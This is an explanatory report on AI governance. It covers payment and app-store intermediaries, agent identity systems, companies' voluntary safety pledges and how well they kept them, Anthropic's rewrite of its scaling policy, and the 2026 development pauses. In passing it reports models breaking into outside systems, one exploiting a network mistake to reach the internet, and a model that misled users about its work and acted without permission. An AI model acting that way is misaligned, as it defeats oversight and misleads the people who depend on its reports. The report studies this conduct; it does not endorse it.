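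xAI gave payment firms more influence over Grok's image generation when it restricted the feature to paying subscribers. Yet The Verge contrasted the firms' long record of acting against child abuse material with their response to Grok. Their rules have also heavily restricted lawful businesses. 404 Media reported that Stripe barred sex workers while profiting from AI platforms that sold sexual images made without consent. A payment firm can punish a product severely, but it usually knows less than an app store about what it does.

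### Identifying AI agents and their owners

An AI agent can browse websites, fill in forms and buy things for its user. The people who run those websites may not know that it is an agent or who is responsible for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems that would give them this information.

One part, identity binding, would link an agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it, as a license plate links a car to its owner. A trusted organization could keep that person's or company's name private and reveal it only when necessary, for instance in a legal case. Each running copy of an agent would also have an ID, which could carry certificates stating, for example, which tools the agent can use or how closely a person supervises it.

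A site would check the ID and could turn away an agent without one or without a required certificate. It could also give agents a separate entrance, called an "agent channel." If a malicious prompt began spreading from agent to agent, the site could close that channel and keep serving people. The site could encourage agents to use the channel by making it faster or letting them send more requests through it.

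The weakness is that a dishonest agent can pretend to be a person and use the ordinary site, because tests meant to tell people from machines are unreliable. Criminals could also steal IDs, and a certificate is only as reliable as the organization that issues it. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

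An ID could still help with accidents involving agents whose owners mean no harm. In the Medicare breach, for example, an ID in the portal's records could have identified the agent as OpenAI's, but only after someone had noticed the break-in.

Parts of such a system already exist. A login or API key can connect an agent to a customer at one service, but it can't identify the agent on other sites or link it to helper agents it creates. In *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, Dey (2026) examined Agentverse, Fetch.ai's platform for running agents. Dey considers it one of the most complete in use, but lists 62 missing capabilities, including some in security. The list covers much more than identification, but it suggests that even specialized platforms are far from offering everything that agents need to operate reliably.

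### Privacy, private power and ways around the rules

These proposals differ greatly in how much they could reduce privacy. Cloud KYC would affect a small number of large companies and use billing data that providers already have. Agent IDs could affect anyone who uses an agent, and a record of the sites an agent visits may reveal its user's health or politics. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, and don't think identity binding suits every use. A reasonable compromise would be to require it for payments and contracts but not for reading public pages.

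Intermediaries can also silence lawful speech. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that appeared to let users make China's leader, Xi Jinping, sing. It cited a software license that banned "religious and political activities." The company later said that the removal request had come from the rights holder, but Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether official pressure was behind it. GitHub had apparently refused to remove similar Xi voice tools worldwide when Chinese authorities asked in 2021.

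GitHub has also shown how an appeal can work. In 2020 it removed a popular tool for downloading YouTube videos after a complaint from the music industry, then restored it on legal advice and set up a $1 million defense fund for other developers. People affected by payment firms' decisions have fewer options. Slashdot's *Visa and Mastercard Are Getting Overwhelmed By Gamer Fury Over Censorship* describes how players blamed the two companies when the game stores Steam and itch.io restricted adult games, and organized a campaign of calls and emails to them. Governments that want intermediaries to enforce more rules should also require them to give reasons and hear appeals.

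Many intermediaries have a stake in what they remove. Microsoft owns GitHub, which in 2021 removed code that exploited flaws in Microsoft's own email software, although security researchers normally publish such code once a fix is available. Apple and Google typically take up to 30% of what users spend inside apps, so removing a popular app costs them money. Musk has threatened to sue Apple for allegedly favoring OpenAI over Grok in its app store, and removing Grok would have strengthened that suspicion.

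The conflict of interest is most serious for cloud providers. Microsoft partners with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have ties to Anthropic. Google also trains its own models. Under a KYC scheme, these companies would often be reporting on a partner or on themselves. Heim and colleagues argue that the rules must also cover a company's internal computing, so that a developer can't avoid them by using its own data centers. Government inspectors would then have to check the providers' records, because nobody else would have both access to them and a reason to look.

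Egan and Heim expect that US rules alone would push some cloud customers abroad, so they want allied countries to adopt similar ones. They suggest that the United States could, if necessary, threaten to withhold chips from countries and companies that don't cooperate. The government has been reluctant to use chip exports so broadly. In March 2026 it withdrew a separate draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country (Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026)).

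Cloud checks would probably be the hardest of these controls to escape, at least for the largest training runs, because a developer that needs 10,000 advanced chips in one place would still find it difficult to move abroad. The maker of a nudify app can easily move abroad, leave the app stores and open a website. The United States does not yet require cloud checks.

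## What AI companies promised, and how much of it they did

Where no law or intermediary makes a developer take precautions, the public depends largely on the developer's own promises. Since 2023, groups of AI companies have made several sets of joint promises, usually at a government's invitation. The main ones, all voluntary, are the White House commitments of July 2023, the Seoul commitments of May 2024 and the Paris call of November 2026.

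### Eight promises to the White House

Seven companies made the first set of promises to President Biden's administration in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to:

1. test their models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, using both staff and outsiders;
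2. share information about risks with governments and other companies;
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft, including by insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways to identify AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how safe they are;
7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. use AI to work on major problems such as climate change and cancer.

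Much of the wording is vague. Under the seventh promise, for example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams," without specifying what power those teams should have. Only the sixth promise involves telling the public anything, so a company could keep the other seven without anyone outside it knowing.

The promises also applied only to some models. The July version covered models more powerful than any then available, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Read strictly, it did not apply to a new model that only matched GPT-4. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best, which brought in developers of weaker models. The companies said they would keep the promises until regulations on the same issues took effect. President Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI did not cancel the promises.

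### The Seoul promise to stop

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai.

These promises are more specific than the White House ones. Each company agreed to assess the severe risks of its frontier models, set thresholds above which those risks would be intolerable without further safeguards, and explain how it planned to keep the risks below them. If it could not keep them there, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all." Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework setting all this out before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

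Companies that promise to stop set their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have crossed them. If a company promises to stop when its model gives "significant" help to a novice making a biological weapon, the company decides what counts as significant. Outsiders could check a promise to stop when the model doubled novices' success rate in a controlled trial. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, notes that even the fuller current frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

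### The Paris call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the third set of promises on November 9, 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. It also lists nine governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone.

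News reports gave different numbers of signatories. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, listed only six of these governments but added a tenth company, Sakana AI. The other governments may have signed later, since the declaration is open to new signatories, but that does not explain why Sakana AI is missing from the other list. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion.

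The developers' firmest promise in Paris was to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This is sensible after a year in which models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems. But it doesn't commit them to using those mechanisms, whereas in Seoul the companies promised to stop under certain conditions. The Paris signatories cite the Seoul commitments as groundwork but set no shared limits on risk.

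Several of the other promises give companies wide discretion. Developers agree to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company that allows little outside testing now could argue that it need not allow more. The signatories recognize the value of better reporting of serious incidents and will explore whether a new mechanism would help. They make more definite promises about test results, agreeing to publish the non-sensitive ones in a standard format and to create a public repository. This would make it easier to compare different companies' warnings about their models.

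The signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize. How much this adds depends on whether a country has such standards and enforces them. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a center for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that nothing in the declaration was objectionable but it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

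### How 16 companies scored on the White House promises

It is too early to judge the Paris call, but researchers have examined the White House commitments in detail. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. Two researchers, working separately, scored all 16 signatories on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 decisions and settled the rest with the other members of the team.

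The researchers gave a company a point only if they found enough evidence in material the company itself had published by the end of 2024, not in news reports or leaks. This was fair in that every company controlled what it disclosed, but it means the study measures disclosure as well as conduct. A company that had excellent security but published nothing about it would score zero on security, the same as a company with none.

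| Company | Indicators met (of 30) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 each | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 each | 50% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 each | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

The published paper gives the average as 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results section. By either figure, the typical company had publicly shown that it was doing about half of what it had promised.

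The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only Anthropic mentioned a program against insider threats, while OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and controls on who could access the weights. The need for secrecy partly excuses the low scores, more here than elsewhere, because a detailed account of a company's defenses could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators without apparent harm. Wang and colleagues note that the promise made little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop models, so some of the zeros are weak evidence about safety.

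Companies averaged 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. Secrecy cannot explain the low average, because a company has to publicize a reward for it to attract reports.

The highest average, 92%, was for identifying AI-generated audio and images, but it was inflated because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. Among the eight that made them, the average was about 84%, still higher than for any other promise. Many of these eight followed an industry standard for labeling content, but Apple was the exception and scored zero.

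Results on the other promises were uneven. All 16 companies met the indicator for joining an information-sharing forum, because they had all joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute examine their models. They were also the only two that tested for every type of risk listed in the first promise. Only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their trust and safety teams real power. No company met the indicator for helping citizens understand AI.

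Some scores may be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with the promise. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The study is therefore most useful for comparing what companies disclose about each promise, and does not measure the share of promises they kept.

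### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, takes a broader approach in its Summer 2026 index, which grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The indicators include test results, military work and protection for whistleblowers, so a bad grade does not always mean a company broke a promise. DeepSeek, for instance, got an F but did not sign the commitments in Seoul.

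Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for two of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of much more capable AI.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | Yes |
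| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

Eight of these companies were also in the previous edition, from December 2025. Between the two editions, Meta's overall grade rose, while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. The reviewers criticized several leading companies for weakening earlier promises to pause development. The evidence predates the break-in at Hugging Face in July and the other incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed later in the year, so none of these affected the grades.

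The grades involve much more judgment than Wang and colleagues' scores. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can see the evidence but not how much the reviewers disagreed. Anthropic's lead over Mistral is too large for such disagreement to matter much, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are only 0.01 apart, so their order isn't meaningful.

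The institute is also not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that it has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. When the institute published the index, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff." Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement the institute organized against building superintelligence. A careful company could reasonably decline to do either. Reviewers who worry less about losing control of AI might also have given much higher grades for existential safety.

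These views probably affect how harsh the grades are more than how the companies rank. Wang and colleagues used a different method and also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the top, with Meta some way behind. But both studies reward companies that publish a lot, which weakens their agreement as evidence about conduct.

Mistral, which came last, objects that the index penalizes open models. It told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt its models and can build in the safety controls they need. It also warned against letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. The objection has some force, because one indicator concerns protecting a model's safeguards from further training, which the developer of an open-weight model can hardly do. But Mistral could have answered the survey or published a full safety framework without changing how it releases models. Z.ai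 also publishes its models' weights, and it scored higher than xAI, whose Grok is a hosted model.

### Late and missing reports

Scores like these can hide individual failures, some of which are easier to establish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, in March 2025 without a safety report, although it had promised the White House that it would publish one for each significant new model. Within days, anyone could use the model for free. Google said the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the report when the model became generally available. Google published a short report about three weeks after the release.

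Google's explanation depends on what counts as a release. A company may have good reasons to test an unfinished model with a small group before completing the paperwork. But the public faces any risks a model has from the day people can use it, even if the company labels it experimental. If that label can postpone the report, the company in effect chooses when the report is due.

By signing the Seoul commitments, Z.ai promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, it had none when the institute's index closed, almost 16 months after the deadline. The institute describes the company's approach as deferring to government guidance. That does not fulfill a promise to set and publish its own thresholds, though it may be a reasonable way to comply with Chinese law. The institute also urges Mistral, another Seoul signatory, to publish a full framework.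 Mistral's argument about open models does not exempt it from this commitment, because it was already developing such models when it signed.

In other cases a company says it has kept a promise and outsiders disagree. Meta claimed to have met its promise to share information by publishing documents on what its models can and can't do. Wang and colleagues counted these as public reporting but not as information sharing, which they said had to go beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its program that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but it did not say that the program covered its AI systems, so it got no point either. These are partly disagreements about wording, and more precise promises would have avoided them.

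### What the pledges changed

Even a perfect score would not show that the promises made companies safer, because the companies may have promised only what they already planned to do. Measuring the effect would require comparing the companies' behavior before and after they signed, or comparing them with similar companies that did not sign. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once, so they could make neither comparison.

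The results suggest that some of the promises described what companies were already doing. The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while those that signed in September averaged less than 45%. The July group had more than 15 months to act, only two more than the September group. Wang and colleagues think the July group more likely scored higher because its business practices already fitted the promises better. All 16 companies also reported what their models could do, which they would want to tell customers anyway.

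Companies did much less to keep promises that were burdensome and brought in no customers, such as protecting model weights from insiders or giving a safety team the power to intervene. In an earlier review for *MIT Technology Review*, a year after the first companies signed, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä similarly found more progress on testing models and marking AI-generated content than on sharing information and reporting publicly.

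The timing of the safety frameworks is the clearest sign that a pledge changed what companies did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so for them the pledge mostly confirmed what they were already doing. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in February 2025, the month of the pledge's deadline. Some of them might have done so eventually anyway, but all four are unlikely to have picked the same month by chance. The deadline probably worked because anyone could see whether a company had met it.

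Publishing a framework is a modest achievement if its thresholds are vague. Companies later improved their frameworks, perhaps more because of law than because of the commitments they made in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached.

The companies' promises to the White House may also have encouraged them to cooperate with each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, in July 2023, the same month they promised to establish or join such a forum. Its six members at the end of 2024 were also the six highest scorers in Wang and colleagues' study. But they were among the largest and best-funded developers, which could explain both their membership and their scores.

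Seven of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index were original signatories of the Seoul commitments. Their average score was about 1.4, compared with about 0.7 for the two that had not signed, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Part of this difference is built in, because signing is one of the index's indicators. Signatories also had both the highest and the lowest scores, with Mistral scoring below both companies that had not signed. This shows that a signature is a poor guide to how careful a company is, though the sample is too small to show that signing had no effect.

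The promises have also helped indirectly, by giving outsiders specific commitments to hold companies to. Critics could call Google's report late because Google had promised one. Tegmark told Axios that the institute's survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies. The institute has an obvious reason to say so, but five of the nine companies answered the latest survey, after showing little interest in the first.

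Future pledges could be much easier to assess if, as Wang and colleagues propose, each company published a report six months after signing that said what it had done about each promise and what it would not otherwise have done. Companies would be tempted to exaggerate how much the pledge had changed their behavior, but outsiders could at least check a dated list of changes. Anthropic already has a public page that matches its actions to its promises. Under this proposal, reports on the Paris call would be due in May 2027, but the signatories did not agree to report by any date.

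## Why companies withdraw promises to pause

Stopping work on a model is probably the most costly thing AI companies have promised to do. In 2023 Anthropic became the first to write such a promise into a safety framework, and it withdrew the promise in February 2026. Later that year OpenAI paused training twice, and Anthropic delayed its next model even though its policy no longer required it to.

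### If-then commitments

Anthropic's promise was an if-then commitment. In such a commitment, the developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards that a model with this capability needs. If a model develops the capability before the safeguards are ready, the developer pauses training or release until they are.

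The demanding part of the commitment applies only if the capability appears, so people who disagree about how soon that will happen can still support it. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier writings on such commitments presented them mainly as a route to regulation, not as a way to get companies to pause voluntarily.

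Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023 and the stricter ASL-3 to more dangerous ones, while Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the first version said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

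In a post about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the threat of a pause would make its staff finish safeguards on time. This seems to have worked, since the company developed classifiers to meet ASL-3 and switched them on in May 2025. It had also hoped that a model reaching a threshold would give governments a reason to act, but this mostly did not happen.

### From a pause to a plan

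Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case it would also press the US government to regulate. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that this clause was in a footnote and made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

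Anthropic also made smaller changes to its policy. In 2024 it doubled the maximum time between full rounds of testing to six months, because the shorter interval had led staff to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it decided that the ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It gave technical reasons for each change, but most of the changes made the policy easier to comply with.

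Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite. The table compares it with the previous version.

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses training or release | No general promise to pause |
| If rivals have weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic promises only modest safeguards unless rivals match stronger ones or it has a clear lead |
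| Protecting weights from theft by governments | A requirement for future models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Protection against chemical and biological misuse | ASL-3 | At least ASL-3, whatever rivals do |
| Published plans and assessments | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A roadmap of safety goals, and a risk report every three to six months |

The roadmap lists goals that Anthropic describes as public targets, not "hard commitments." The company grades its own progress. By April it had met two of the goals by launching research projects on unusually strong security and completing an internal report on how changes to data storage could improve its safeguards.

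In its risk reports, Anthropic must estimate the overall danger from its public models, and from internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and explain why the benefits justify that danger. It may argue that a risky model adds little danger because rivals' models are already dangerous. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers models that could greatly speed up research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

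An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains some promises to delay. If Anthropic is about to build such a model and has clear evidence that nobody else will do so soon, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. It will also wait if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Both promises depend on evidence about rivals that Anthropic may not have.

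Anthropic has since made smaller revisions. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate (Anthropic, 2026, version log). Every company has that freedom, so the clarification adds no commitment. Later that month it let the Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, the company still describes the policy as a voluntary framework.

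### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

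The second reason was that governments had done little. Anthropic had expected the world to take the dangers seriously by the time it reached the higher thresholds, but found that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. California, New York and the European Union had begun to require published safety frameworks, as Anthropic acknowledged, but none of these laws required its rivals to pause if it did.

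Finally, some of the safeguards it expected to need were beyond any single company. The research organization RAND has described a security standard meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model's weights. RAND considers the standard "currently not possible" and expects reaching it to require help from national security agencies.

These reasons rest on the argument that if Anthropic stopped while its competitors continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the strongest models. The company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who, speaking to TIME, questioned whether it made sense to bind the company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead."

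The argument about ambiguity is well supported, but a company can deal with it by taking precautions whenever it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, as Anthropic did for biology in 2025. The argument about impossible safeguards is weaker than it looks, because a pause clause exists for the case in which safeguards are not ready. If nobody can build them, the clause requires a long pause. Anthropic's real objection is that a long pause would do no good unless others paused too.

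Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one, for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks from a model with harmful goals. The new policy does not require this, though the risk reports may include some of the same information.

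### The case for and against the change

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, such a release would have visibly broken a promise, which could have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. A pause would also have been a convincing warning to everyone else. A report that calls the risk too high and then justifies the release will not have the same effect.

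They also criticize how much Anthropic still judges for itself. It could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve every model above a certain capability. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it had been.

Those who favor the change think it is better to admit a constraint than to keep a promise the company would not follow. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If Anthropic had kept the pause clause and used the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that each model added little danger, even when that was untrue. The old policy also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold that triggered expensive requirements. Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's better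 safeguard if the cost is similar.

On balance, Williams and Freund prefer honesty to an empty promise. Mowshowitz agrees in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but is more critical. He thinks admitting the change was better than quietly breaking the promise just before a release, but that Anthropic now relies on arguments that it judges to be reasonable itself. The case for honesty is sound but limited. It would be stronger if Anthropic had corrected the many people who believed the old promise was binding, which Williams and Freund say it failed to do.

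Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in the Seoul pledge to stop if they could not keep a model's risks below their own thresholds. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is hard to reconcile with that pledge, because it lets the company proceed with a high-risk model if rivals' models are dangerous too. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if a model may have crossed the threshold for "Critical" hacking ability, OpenAI must strengthen its safeguards before development can resume, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). This rule covers training as well as release. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without regulators. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index criticized several leading developers for weakening their pledges.

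### A game between two companies

A simple game shows why a company might break a promise to pause even if it would prefer that everyone paused. Two companies each choose to pause or continue. The payoffs are invented and combine profit and safety, and higher numbers are better. The table gives one company's payoffs, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
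| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 4 | 1 |

Continuing earns a company 4 instead of 3 if its rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival continues. Each company therefore does better by continuing whatever the other does, so both continue and earn 1, although both would have earned 3 by pausing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in economics.

Now suppose someone imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that continues. Continuing then earns 2 if the rival pauses and −1 if the rival continues, so pausing is better in both cases. Any penalty greater than 1 would have this effect. The penalty could be a fine, but a public promise to pause has the same effect if a company that breaks it would lose enough customers, staff and trust. Withdrawing the promise removes that penalty.

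A penalty that reaches only one company works badly. That company will pause, because it gets 0 by pausing and −1 by continuing, while its rival continues and gets 4. Opponents of American restrictions who point to Chinese developers fear this outcome.

The game changes if winning the race alone is worth less. A company may believe, for instance, that a model built in a hurry could escape its control, or that a rival's accident would hurt the whole industry. In this version, each company gets 4 if both pause, and a company that continues alone gets 3.

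| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Company continues | 3 | 1 |

The company now wants to do whatever its rival does. It will pause without the threat of a penalty, but only if it is reasonably sure that the rival will pause too. If the rival pauses with probability *p*, the average payoff is 4*p* from pausing and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from continuing. Pausing is better when *p* is more than one half.

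A joint pause becomes harder to achieve with more companies. Suppose a pause is worthwhile only if four rivals all join it, and each has an independent 80% chance of joining. The chance that all four pause is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At those odds, each company might sincerely want a joint pause and still continue developing AI.

### The pauses of 2026

In both versions of the game, a company that pauses alone earns 0, so it has no reason to do so. But OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some work or releases in 2026 without an agreement between them.

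| | What stopped | Why | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | General release of Mythos | Hacking ability | About four months |
| OpenAI, August | One stage of training for its latest models | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible hacking ability | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | A model got onto the internet | 11 days |
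| OpenAI, soon afterward | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and acting without permission in tests | Permanent |
| Anthropic, November | Training of its next model | No particular incident | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Misuse detection not good enough | No fixed date |

OpenAI's slowdown began on August 7, when the company stopped some work on Astra, a model it had not yet released, because it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities," as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns*. On August 18 it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face break-in as the two developments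 behind the company's concern.

An if-then commitment therefore contributed to a pause, six months after Anthropic gave up its own commitment. OpenAI also avoided the problem of ambiguous thresholds by acting on the possibility that Astra had crossed one.

The pause delayed OpenAI's research because the company had to rebuild the environments in which it trains and tests models. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Investors were disappointed that revenue, at $6.7 billion for the second quarter, was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected to release the next model soon and said the pause would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra, the model that had caused the alarm, was on sale within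 five weeks, and by September 11 customers were using it so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, as reported by Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

The second pause began after September 20, when a research model in training exploited a mistake in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

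Soon after announcing that pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model had more often misled users about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business. That description is reasonable, because customers don't want an agent that lies about its work. OpenAI also planned to train later models from the same base, so it did not lose everything it had spent.

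The game can explain OpenAI's pauses if the incidents changed the company's payoffs. A company whose models have just broken into someone else's computers faces angry victims and politicians, and another break-in could be much worse for it. Continuing without repairs then carries a penalty even if no law imposes one. This would also explain why both pauses followed an obvious problem and why most of the work resumed within weeks, once OpenAI had made repairs. It gives little reason to expect a company to pause over a danger that has not yet caused an embarrassing incident.

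Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it was meant to improve security and alignment (how well a model acts as people intend). Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

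Amodei also announced that newly trained models that advance the frontier are barred from helping with research on more capable models for their first 14 days. Safety research is exempt. General releases of new frontier models are on hold until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough. The best evidence that the delay is real is the prospectus for its stock market listing, where Anthropic told investors in October that it had put off training a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the company probably did move the date.

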